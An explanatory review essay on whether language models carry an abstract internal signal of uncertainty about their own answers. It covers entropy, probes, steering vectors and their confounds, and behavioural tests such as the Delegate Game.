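# Do language models hold a general internal signal of uncertainty about their own decisions?

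## What it would mean for a model to represent its own uncertainty

Large language models produce text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. People increasingly rely on what these models write, so it matters whether a model can tell which of its answers are less reliable, and whether it uses that information to decline a question or pass it to someone else. Psychologists call the human version of this ability metacognition, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. Researchers can make a model more cautious or bolder by editing its internal activations, but it is unclear whether these edits act on a general internal signal of uncertainty or on narrower cues tied to the wording and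 layout of particular prompts.

Suppose a prompt tells a model to reply with one word, "lamp" or "river", and gives no reason to prefer either. The model gives "lamp" a probability of 0.88 and "river" 0.12. In one sense it is fairly settled, because it would pick "lamp" most of the time. There is also no chance of error, since neither word can be wrong. Yet if asked how confident it is, the model might write 50% or 99%. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* uses this kind of choice between two options with no correct answer. The example is useful because we have to decide what "unsure" means before we can say whether the model is unsure.

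### From activations to probabilities

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer every token position carries a long vector of numbers, and the sequence of these vectors is the residual stream: *VIAS* (2026) describes it as the running representation that each layer reads from and writes to, and that the model uses to choose the next token. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the current position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, and gets one score per token. These scores are the logits, $z_i$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

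$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, a difference of 2 in favour of "lamp" gives almost exactly the 0.88 and 0.12 above.

Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For "lamp" the term is about 0.16 and for "river" about 0.37, so the entropy is about 0.53 bits. An even split would give 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and complete certainty would give 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applies the same formula to answer choices in its tests for bias, and treats a high value as a sign that the model either is unsure or has no preference, two cases that the formula doesn't distinguish.

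Researchers search for directions, which are lines through activation space along which some property, such as confidence, seems to vary. A probe is a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the activation's components, that learns to predict a quantity from the activation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that confidence could be read from activations at token positions where editing those activations changed nothing.

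A steering vector is a tool for making such edits. In its commonest form it is a difference of means. Take a set $\mathcal{H}$ of examples with the property and a set $\mathcal{L}$ without it, average the activations $h^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$ over each, and subtract:

$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{L}} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

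Then, while the model runs on a new prompt, researchers replace $h^{(\ell)}$ with $h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v^{(\ell)}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Kumaran and colleagues used 25 trials that the model had rated "almost certain" and 25 it had rated "no chance", scaled the resulting vector to 3% of the activation's usual length, and multiplied it by 2 or 5. Subtracting the vector pushes the model towards low confidence.

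The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the confident trials had shorter answers, the vector would partly reflect answer length. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) projects individual activations onto the line through the two means, which shows whether the examples separate along it but not which difference accounts for the separation.

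### Four things that go by the name of uncertainty

Output entropy measures only how spread out the model's distribution is, whereas the chance of being correct also depends on the world. When a model reliably picks the same wrong answer, its entropy and its chance of being right are both near zero. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separate the two by defining output consistency as $1 - H/\log M$ for $M$ options (with the logarithm in the same base as the entropy). Consistency runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single certain answer, and is 0.47 for the lamp and the river. The researchers trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy. On medical questions from topics outside its training set, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with its consistency but only 0.81 with its actual accuracy, and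 it greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions it reliably got wrong. So even a probe trained to predict correctness can end up tracking the spread of the model's answers.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how confident it is. Steyvers and Peters distinguish two ways to grade it, calibration and sensitivity. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives at 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Sensitivity is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is commonly measured as the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with 0.5 being chance. A model that always overstates its confidence by twenty points has poor calibration but may have excellent sensitivity. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared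 stated confidence with answer probability, the probability a model gives to the option it chose, in four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Answer probability scored between 0.62 and 0.80 on this measure of sensitivity, while confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it.

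A text can also describe uncertainty that isn't the model's own. A prompt may contain a forecaster who thinks rain is unlikely, or an instruction to act like a fair coin, and the model has to process that content to continue the text. The model's output distribution need not reflect the uncertainty described. In the 2026 paper *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model gave a single answer in more than 94% of calls for every target distribution that spread answers over several options. Requesting a 30/70 split changed which answer dominated but did not produce the split.

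Models also don't fully separate the uncertainty described in a text from their own. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models assigned the same phrase, such as "likely", a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they held to be true. Steyvers and Peters read the same line of research as evidence that models are worse than people at separating a speaker's belief from their own. This matters for steering because a vector made from texts about people in doubt might carry the concept of doubt, which any competent model needs to understand a novel, and have no connection to how certain the model is of its own answer.

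A forced choice with no right answer, such as "lamp" or "river", removes one of these confusions. High entropy on factual questions tends to go along with obscure topics, hard wording and a low chance of being correct, and a probe can succeed by picking up any of them. In the forced choice, the entropy depends on how far the model leans towards one option. An even split is still ambiguous, since it may reflect indifference rather than doubt. And if the experimenter changes the entropy by instructing the model to be uncertain, the prompt once again contains a description of uncertainty.

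### Making the claim testable

The claim is that models hold a signal of uncertainty that is *abstract*, *independent of the prompt*, and *about their own decisions*. Any one of these three parts could be false even if the other two were true.

Neuroscience offers a test for whether a representation is "abstract". Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, give the example of shapes that come in two colours. If a linear decoder trained to tell red circles from red triangles also works on blue ones, the direction that codes for shape doesn't depend on colour, and they call shape abstract in that representation. Information can be decodable without being abstract. In one of their two monkeys, a decoder could recover the task rule from brain activity while the rule cue was on screen,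 but decoders trained in some conditions did no better than chance in others. The equivalent test for a language model is to fit an uncertainty probe or steering vector on, say, geography questions with lettered options and try it on arithmetic questions with numbered ones. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports many vectors that fail this kind of test, working on the dataset they came from but falling close to chance on others. Passing is more informative when the conditions differ more, because transfer between tasks that offer the same word for "abstain" may depend on that word.

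A "prompt-independent" signal should survive rewording and also form when nothing in the prompt asks about confidence. The second condition can be tested in transformers of this kind because a token's activation cannot depend on later tokens. Kumaran and colleagues placed the request for a confidence rating after the question and answer, and steered activations at the line break directly after the answer, before the request. In Gemma 3 27B, this shifted the rating the model later gave, which is hard to explain if the model works out its confidence only on request. This result doesn't establish that the same direction would work for a different task.

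A signal of uncertainty about the model's own decisions has to track the model's own distribution over answers, not difficulty in general or the doubts of a character in the text. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests for this by comparing the confidence Llama-3.1-8B states with the spread of its answers in a separate pass, where it only answers the question. A stricter test would use questions on which two models differ in how settled their answers are, and check that each model's signal follows its own answers. Without a check like this, a general sense of which questions are hard could be mistaken for self-knowledge.

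### Two accounts of why steering works

On the shared-signal account, a model forms one abstract uncertainty signal as it works out an answer, whatever the prompt. Several behaviours depend on this signal, including stated confidence, abstention and delegation. Steering works, on this account, because the added vector increases or decreases the signal.

The surface-feature account does not require a common signal. On this account, the vector works through whatever distinguished the examples used to build it, such as an instruction to sound unsure, hedging words, the token for "abstain", or the letter attached to an answer. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* draws a similar contrast between reusable internal representations and task-specific heuristics shaped by prompts and surface cues.

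The second account deserves to be taken seriously. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors for judging social behaviour from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then shuffled which letter had which meaning, without changing the vectors. On that dataset, the vectors followed the old letters more than the meanings under every reshuffling. Testing only with the original letters would have missed this, because the vectors worked there. On another dataset of social judgements, the vectors followed the meanings more, so the problem does not always occur, and none of these experiments concerned uncertainty.

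The same mistake could arise with entropy in the lamp and river example. Suppose a vector only lowers the logit of "lamp" by 1. On a prompt where "lamp" led by 2, the gap shrinks to 1 and entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits, which looks like induced doubt. On a prompt where "river" led by 2, the gap widens to 3 and entropy falls to 0.28 bits. A vector that acted on uncertainty itself would raise entropy in both cases. Adding a vector just before the unembedding can't do this because, normalisation aside, it shifts the gap by the same amount in the same direction on every prompt. The vector has to act through later layers, or through the normalisation step that rescales the activation before the logits are computed. Models do have neurons that act through normalisation. Kumaran and colleagues cite work by Stolfo and colleagues on "entropy neurons", which change the scale by writing to directions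 that have almost no direct effect on the logits.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Even if one signal exists, it could be either of two different things. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017), a theoretical paper about people, explains the difference with a simple task. Something moves left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). The observer receives a noisy internal sample $X_{act}$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and answers "right" ($a=1$) if the sample is positive and "left" ($a=-1$) otherwise. Confidence, $z = P(a=d)$, is the probability that the answer is correct given the observer's information.

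First-order confidence is a readout of the signal that made the choice. If left and right are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$z = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

which is a softmax over two options whose logits differ by $2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2$. The natural counterpart in a language model is therefore answer probability. Such confidence never drops below 0.5, because any evidence strong enough to make the observer doubt the answer would have changed the answer.

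Second-order confidence evaluates the choice separately, using another sample, $X_{conf}$, that is correlated with $X_{act}$ but not identical to it. It also treats the action as evidence about the value of $X_{act}$. Suppose both samples have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the observer has answered "left" while $X_{conf}$ is 1, which favours right. Confidence in "left" is then about 0.35, so the observer can recognise a probable mistake. If $X_{conf}$ is 0, which favours neither side, confidence is still about 0.7 because the choice itself is evidence for "left". As the two samples become identical, the model reduces to the first-order one. Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice. This can also push confidence below 0.5, so error detection rules out the simplest first-order model but doesn't establish a second-order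 one.

Researchers disagree about whether language models do anything second-order. Kumaran and colleagues argue that stated confidence draws on more than token probabilities, including an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Steyvers and Peters suspect that models may not form such evaluations unless a prompt calls for them. The meanings of the terms also vary between papers. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses "first-order" for the uncertainty that output probabilities express and "second-order" for the uncertainty that the model can put into words. But a model could simply report its own probabilities in words, and that would still be first-order in Fleming and Daw's sense.

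The theory needs care when applied to models rather than people. A language model often samples its answer, so it will say "river" in about 12% of runs, and reading out the probability of that choice then gives 0.12 without any second evaluation. The floor of 0.5 holds only when there are two options and the model always takes the likelier one. In the forced choice, there is also no $d$ for the answer to match, so confidence as Fleming and Daw define it does not exist. An experiment there can still test whether the quantity that governs the split between the options also governs what the model reports or whether it defers. A signal that tracked only the gap between two logits would count as shared if all these behaviours drew on it, while a much richer second-order evaluation that affected only stated confidence would not.

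## What successful steering can and cannot prove

In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) gave an early version of the argument that successful steering shows a model has an abstract uncertainty signal. They had Mixtral-8x7B play a game with two buttons, each paying a random number of points, and write a short thought before every choice. The model tended to settle on one button after a few rounds, even when both paid the same on average. At each round, they sampled 25 replies to estimate the entropy of the choice. To build a steering vector, they subtracted each game's average activation from the activations in its rounds, then averaged the results across all rounds, giving more weight to those with high entropy. Adding this vector raised the entropy of the model's choices and made words such as "variance" and "uncertainty"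 more common in its thoughts. The same vector also worked when the prompt described slot machines instead of buttons. Rahn and colleagues concluded that the model "possesses and uses an explicit representation" of its uncertainty.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Adding one vector to a model's activations shifts behaviour related to uncertainty, such as the entropy of its choices or how often it abstains.
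2. The vector does this on prompts, tasks and models other than the ones that supplied it.
3. The surface features of these settings differ.
4. So the vector acts on something the settings share, namely the model's uncertainty about its own decisions.

Experiments can check steps 1 to 3 directly. Step 4 is an inference, and it can fail even when the other three hold.

### The same vector or the same recipe

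Step 1 is easy to satisfy if we count any expression of doubt. In an example from *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), adding an "ambiguity" vector led a model to write that a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year was slightly ambiguous. This changed what the model wrote about the question, but it may not have made the model any less certain about which of the four dates to choose.

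Step 2 treats two kinds of success as one. Rahn and colleagues reused the same vector in the same model when they went from buttons to slot machines. When they went from Mixtral to another model, DBRX, they repeated the procedure and built a new vector from DBRX's own activations. The second result shows that the procedure is reliable, but it might be reliable because it always finds whichever direction raises the logit of the word "abstain". It would then succeed in every model merely by making that word more likely. Only the reuse of one vector within one model is direct evidence about whether a single signal serves several tasks in that model. Even within a model, an experimenter who picks a new layer or strength for each task has refitted part of the procedure.

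*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that a vector must be translated before it can be used in another model, because the two models' activations have different dimensions and axes. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between three models on neutral text and used them to carry over a vector for "unknown". The carried vector produced between 30% and 79% of the extra abstentions that the receiving model's own vector produced on shaky wrong answers. This is stronger evidence than refitting, because the maps were fitted without any labels for uncertainty. But it shows only that the models arrange some piece of information in similar ways, and that could be a surface feature they all learned from similar text.

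Step 3 is a matter of degree. The button and slot-machine prompts describe different objects, but both offer two options, list the points won so far and ask for a thought followed by an action. Both games also have early and late rounds. Entropy fell quickly as each game went on, so the weighting favours early rounds, and the vector must point partly from late rounds towards early ones. A vector that represented only "this game has just begun" would plausibly encourage exploration in both games, even though it would represent a fact about the prompt rather than how the model leans between the options.

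Changing the prompt format can reveal much more than changing the objects. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied function vectors, which sum the outputs of the few attention heads that do most to make a model perform a task shown by examples. For the same concept, such as "antonym", vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. In one example with Llama 3.1 70B, adding the multiple-choice antonym vector to an open-ended prompt ending in "salty" most increased the probability of an opening bracket, the character that comes before the answer letter in the multiple-choice prompts. The increase was 53 percentage points. These experiments did not concern uncertainty, but an uncertainty vector from lettered questions could easily encode the answer format too, and testing it on other lettered questions would not reveal this.

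### Five rival explanations

Suppose steps 1 to 3 all hold for some vector. At least five explanations other than a shared uncertainty signal remain open.

A steering vector may work by making a particular answer token, such as "abstain" or the letter B, more likely. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, passed steering vectors through the model's unembedding matrix to see which tokens they promoted. The score for the target token correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. Part of this correlation comes from the method, since Billa measured success as a rise in that token's probability, but many experiments on abstention measure success in much the same way.

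A steering vector may encode an instruction to act unsure, or an unsure tone, rather than uncertainty itself. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* took its direction from prompts that told models to be more or less certain, so the direction could encode the request. A commenter on the LessWrong post *measuring activation control in llms* raises the same worry about models asked to think about bread, whose activations may record that bread was the requested topic as well as any thought about bread. Tone can also affect decisions through the text a model writes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) inserted written confidence tags into models' reasoning without editing any activations. A tag reading 10% made all four models more likely to correct course than a high-confidence tag did, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. A steering vector that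 only makes a model write more hedges may therefore change its decisions through those hedges. This could explain Rahn and colleagues' result, since their model wrote out a thought before each choice.

Like a probe, a steering vector can track a question's difficulty or familiarity, such as hard wording or an obscure topic, without tracking how settled the model's answer is. Sadeghi and Becker built their "unknown" vector by comparing questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts with questions it did answer correctly. Abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the first group, so the vector mainly contrasts questions the model would decline with questions it would get right. The obscurity of the subject could account for much of that contrast.

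**General disruption.** Any large enough disturbance can disrupt the model's computation and make its output probabilities more even. Even a small shift from a vector unrelated to uncertainty will have its largest effect where the model is unsure. If a vector shifts the gap between two logits by a small amount $\delta$, the probability $p$ of the first option changes by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is $0.25\,\delta$ at an even split but only $0.018\,\delta$ when the logits are 4 apart. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the "unknown" vector turned 18% to 44% of unstable wrong answers into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% of stable ones. Random vectors produced a weaker version of this contrast, so at least part of it may come from general disruption rather than an uncertainty signal.

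**Several separate signals moved together.** Suppose abstention depends on a direction $a$ and stated confidence on a direction $b$ at right angles to it. Steering along $v = a + b$ moves both. A difference of means tends to produce such a vector when the two signals rise and fall together in the examples. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a linear probe could separate agreement meant to please the user from agreement with a fact, but steering along a direction computed from both did not appear to target one more than the other. Uncertainty may also involve separate signals. Braun and colleagues divide it into four categories, including ambiguity and conflicting evidence, and steer each along its own direction.

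The explanations make different predictions:

| Account | Options swapped | Prompt reworded | Random vectors of equal size | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | Entropy moves the same way in both orders | Effect survives | Little effect | Several behaviours stop tracking how settled the answer is |
| Token push | Entropy change reverses | Effect fails when the answer words change | Little effect | That token becomes less likely; other behaviours stay put |
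| "Act unsure" | Same way in both orders | Effect survives; hedging also appears where there is nothing to decide | Little effect | Instructions to sound unsure lose force; uninstructed choices stay put |
| Difficulty or familiarity | Same way in both orders | Effect survives unless the new wording looks easier or harder | Little effect | Behaviour stops tracking difficulty but still tracks how settled the answer is |
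| General disruption | Entropy rises in both orders | Effect survives, with errors on unrelated tasks | Similar effect | Removing other directions does as much harm |
| Several signals | Same way in both orders | Some behaviours still shift, others don't | Little effect | Removing one component changes one behaviour |

The table shows tendencies, and a real vector may combine several of the rows. Swapping the options can rule out only a token push, and random vectors mainly help rule out disruption. An "act unsure" vector gives results much like those of a shared signal in every column except the last.

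Random vectors are also a weaker control than they seem. Most random directions matter little to later layers, so a random vector of the same length as the real one may disturb the model much less. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) describes two stricter versions. One keeps the original examples but reverses a random half of the "with minus without" pairs before averaging, which removes the meaning and keeps everything else about the procedure the same. The other adjusts the strength of each random vector until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. Flipping the vector's sign is a further check that takes almost no extra work. Subtracting an uncertainty vector should make the model more decided, whereas disruption should tend to flatten the output with either sign.

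### Why swapping the options separates a push from a change in certainty

As in the lamp and river example, lowering one answer's logit can raise entropy when that answer is more likely and reduce it when the other is. The table compares the effect of subtracting 2 from answer A's logit with that of a vector that halves both logits.

| Logits of A and B | Entropy before | After subtracting 2 from A | After halving both |
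|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.53 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.84 bits |
| 0 and 2 | 0.53 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.84 bits |

The subtraction closes the gap of 2 in the first row but widens it to 4 in the second, while halving shrinks it to 1 in both rows. Reversing the model's preference therefore reverses the effect of the subtraction but doesn't change the effect of halving.

An average over many prompts can hide the difference between subtraction and halving. Models often favour one letter or position, so A may lead on most prompts. If it leads on 80% of them, subtraction gives a mean entropy of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.13 = 0.83$ bits, and halving gives 0.84. An experimenter who reports only the average could not tell the two apart. If A leads on exactly half the prompts, the average does distinguish them, because subtraction gives 0.56 bits, barely above the starting point.

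The swap has to reverse the model's preference between tokens, not just the layout. This usually works with lettered answers, because moving the favoured answer from A to B should give B the highest logit. But a model that picks A regardless of content will keep the same logits after the swap, which makes the test uninformative. It is safer to group the prompts by which token had the highest logit before steering and report the change in entropy for each group. For abstention, the equivalent is to change the word or letter that stands for declining.

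Passing the test shows that steering does more than apply a fixed push, but it rules out little else. Halving the logits would also pass, and that is the same as doubling the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The temperature setting is not the model's own representation of uncertainty.

### Sufficient, necessary and unique

If a vector raises entropy in both orders and on reworded prompts, while random vectors have no effect, we can make the fairly strong claim that adding it is enough to make the model less decided. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats steering as evidence that a direction is sufficient in a given context, and ablation as evidence that it is necessary over a given range of inputs. Steering may also bypass the computation that would normally produce the signal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability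 Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit to refusal. If editing a layer changes how often a model refuses, we may conclude that it does so under the tested conditions, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism.

A direction can control a behaviour without being part of how the model normally produces it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of a component of the activation that has the same value on every possible input. Adding a large number to this component may well change what the model writes, but the component cannot carry information about anything because it never varies. Copying its value from one real prompt to another would therefore change nothing. The copying test has an advantage over steering here because it only uses values that the model itself produces.

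Successful steering is weaker evidence of how a model normally works when the steering vector is much larger than the differences that occur naturally in the model's activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish, and compared this with a prompt in which they had shuffled the answers. A steering vector restored much of the correct behaviour on the shuffled prompt, but it was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. As a benchmark, the researchers copied in the correct activations at every later layer. The full-size vector achieved 54% of the benchmark's effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but less than 2% in either model when reduced to natural size. Copying in the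 correct activation at only the steered layer also achieved less than 2%, so the information may normally sit elsewhere or be spread over several places. They tested only one task and one layer in each model. Still, steering studies of uncertainty should compare the vector's size with natural differences, and few do. A vector that is small relative to the whole activation, as in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, can still be large relative to the usual difference between a sure trial and an unsure one.

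Evidence of necessity is harder to get. In *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, for example, ablation had weaker and more selective effects than steering. A weak effect is ambiguous because the model may not normally use the direction, or it may also hold the same information elsewhere and use that instead. A strong effect still needs controls, since removing a large part of the activation can disrupt the model regardless of what information that part carries.

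Successful steering also cannot prove that a steering vector is the only one with its effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) approximates the change in the logits from a small intervention as $\alpha J v$, where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $J$ is the matrix of slopes linking activations to logits. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ leaves the effect unchanged in this approximation. Suppose later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates. The vectors $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ then have the same effect, although they point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.92).

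Different steering vectors can have the same effect, but the published evidence is less clear about how far this extends. The matrix $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, so a $v_0$ that makes no difference on one prompt may matter on another, and testing on more varied prompts narrows the set of equivalent vectors. In one example, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 gave nearly the same outputs, but so would two vectors that each had very little effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives clearer evidence, finding that steering vectors trained for the same task from different random seeds had low cosine similarity to each other.

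Different vectors can produce the same steering effect, so the success of one vector doesn't show that its direction is the uncertainty signal. For the same reason, two tasks may use the same signal even if their vectors have low similarity. The angle between the vectors is therefore weak evidence, and it is more informative to test each vector on the other task.

A model could contain an abstract signal that has little effect on its behaviour. Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads by how consistently they encoded a concept across formats, and separately by how much they drove the answer. The top five heads on the two lists did not overlap in any of the four models. In a related result for truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that, at equal side effects, the direction that best detected it had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the plain difference of means. So a good probe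 and a good steering vector for uncertainty, if found separately, might not capture the same signal.

A more demanding test is whether later computation uses the edited value according to its meaning. In a toy setting, Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden bit through a series of moves, then flipped the bit internally without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for comparable random edits. The result also changed with the next move, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to compute with rather than a fixed answer.

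The equivalent test for uncertainty would vary the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 when $c = 1$ and 0.75 when $c = 3$. An edit that lowers a model's confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 should therefore make it abstain when the penalty is 3 points but still answer when the penalty is 1. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a vector that merely promotes the word "abstain".

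## Behavioural experiments: do models act on their own uncertainty?

Researchers can run a penalty test by stating the penalty in the prompt, without editing the model's activations. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 10 points a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure, and at 100 points only when it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 51% when the penalty was 10 or more. Its choices to answer or abstain matched what that confidence implied only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

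A model could fail this test even if an uncertainty signal drives its abstention, so the result is weaker evidence against that idea than it first appears. To pass, a model needs both a signal that ranks questions by how likely it is to be right and a cut-off that moves with the penalty. A model with an excellent ranking but a fixed, very low cut-off would fail. Wang and colleagues also note that an unstated internal probability might fit the decisions better than stated confidence does. It is therefore more informative to hold the stakes fixed and test whether a model declines the questions on which it is less confident.

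### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) uses a game to test whether models act on their own uncertainty. The game is adapted from experiments that let animals opt out of hard trials. It starts with a baseline test, in which the model answers every question alone. Ackerman records whether each answer is right and, where the provider returns token probabilities, the entropy over the answer options. The questions come from GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts), each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

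In the game, the prompt shows 50 earlier questions with the model's own baseline answers and a record of which questions a teammate got right. The model then either answers a new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. The prompt contains no request for a confidence rating.

A model that uses its own uncertainty should delegate most on questions where its baseline answer was wrong or had high entropy. A model that only recognises hard-looking questions would do much the same, so Ackerman reports partial correlations. These measure how closely two variables $x$ and $y$ go together once a third, $z$, is held fixed:

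$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose entropy and delegation correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.6 with how hard the question looks. Controlling for apparent difficulty reduces the correlation between entropy and delegation to 0.22, so apparent difficulty explains most of the original relationship. Ackerman's controls included the subject, human difficulty ratings, answer type, question length and the share of non-alphabetic characters. For models with token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

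Many of the 17 models still showed a significant relationship between baseline correctness and delegation, but the highest partial correlation was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four question sets. When baseline entropy replaced correctness, the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. Entropy is the fairer measure because a model can only act on the signal it has, and the probability of a model's top answer was a mediocre guide to correctness. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Even a partial correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation in delegation left after the controls.

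Newer models generally did better. All 17 came out between February 2024 and August 2025, so today's models may well score higher. Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions, or between answer formats. An earlier interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, had seemed to find a difference between question types, since eight of eleven models gained accuracy by delegating on GPQA but only two did on SimpleQA. Much of that gap came from where models set their cut-offs for delegating. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o delegated too rarely to benefit, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too often. In the later study, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet lifted the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

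Difficulty cues often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. Some cues were misleading, since nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted delegation went with *higher* baseline accuracy. For example, several models delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they had done better than average on such questions. An accurate signal of the model's own chance of answering correctly would not produce that pattern, so this is fairly direct evidence that the models rely on how difficult a question looks.

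A model could also delegate when unsure without assessing its own uncertainty, because the letter for "delegate" competes with the answer letters at the same token position. For example, if "delegate" has a logit of 2, it is the top choice when four answers have logits of 1, but not when one answer has a logit of 3. Ackerman therefore tested a version of the game in which the model first outputs only whether it will answer, then sees the question again. In the handful of models tested, the effect generally persisted but was smaller. Competition between tokens may therefore explain part of the original result, but probably not all of it.

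### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the question

Ackerman's controls can only remove cues that somebody thought to measure. Comparing models with each other avoids this limit, since a model with private information about its own answers should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Given only the question, Llama predicted when Qwen would be right about as well as Qwen did, and the two were also about equally good at predicting when Llama would be right.

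This favours the difficulty explanation but doesn't prove it. The Delegate Game showed that correctness is a noisy measure of how settled an answer is. Two large models trained on similar text may also be unsure about mostly the same questions, which would leave little private information to detect.

People and models also partly agree about which questions are hard. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight base models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. It measured uncertainty from the models' output probabilities, not their stated confidence, and compared it with how divided people had been over the same questions. The correlations were generally positive but weak to moderate on multiple-choice questions, and almost absent when models wrote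 free answers. Instruction tuning tended to weaken these correlations, and it often worsened calibration on multiple-choice questions.

So output entropy partly reflects a property of the question that people also respond to. In Gemma 2 9B, the best measure based on output probabilities correlated with human disagreement at 0.32, while a linear probe on the activations reached about 0.6. Since a probe can evidently recover how much people disagree about a question, we should be cautious about treating probe results as evidence of the model's uncertainty about its own decision.

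### The Second Chance Game

A model might know what it is going to answer without knowing how sure it is. Ackerman's second game tests whether the model knows what it would answer. Ackerman shows the model a question from the baseline test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong (whether or not it was), and asks for a different one. The prompt does not include the previous answer, so to avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said.

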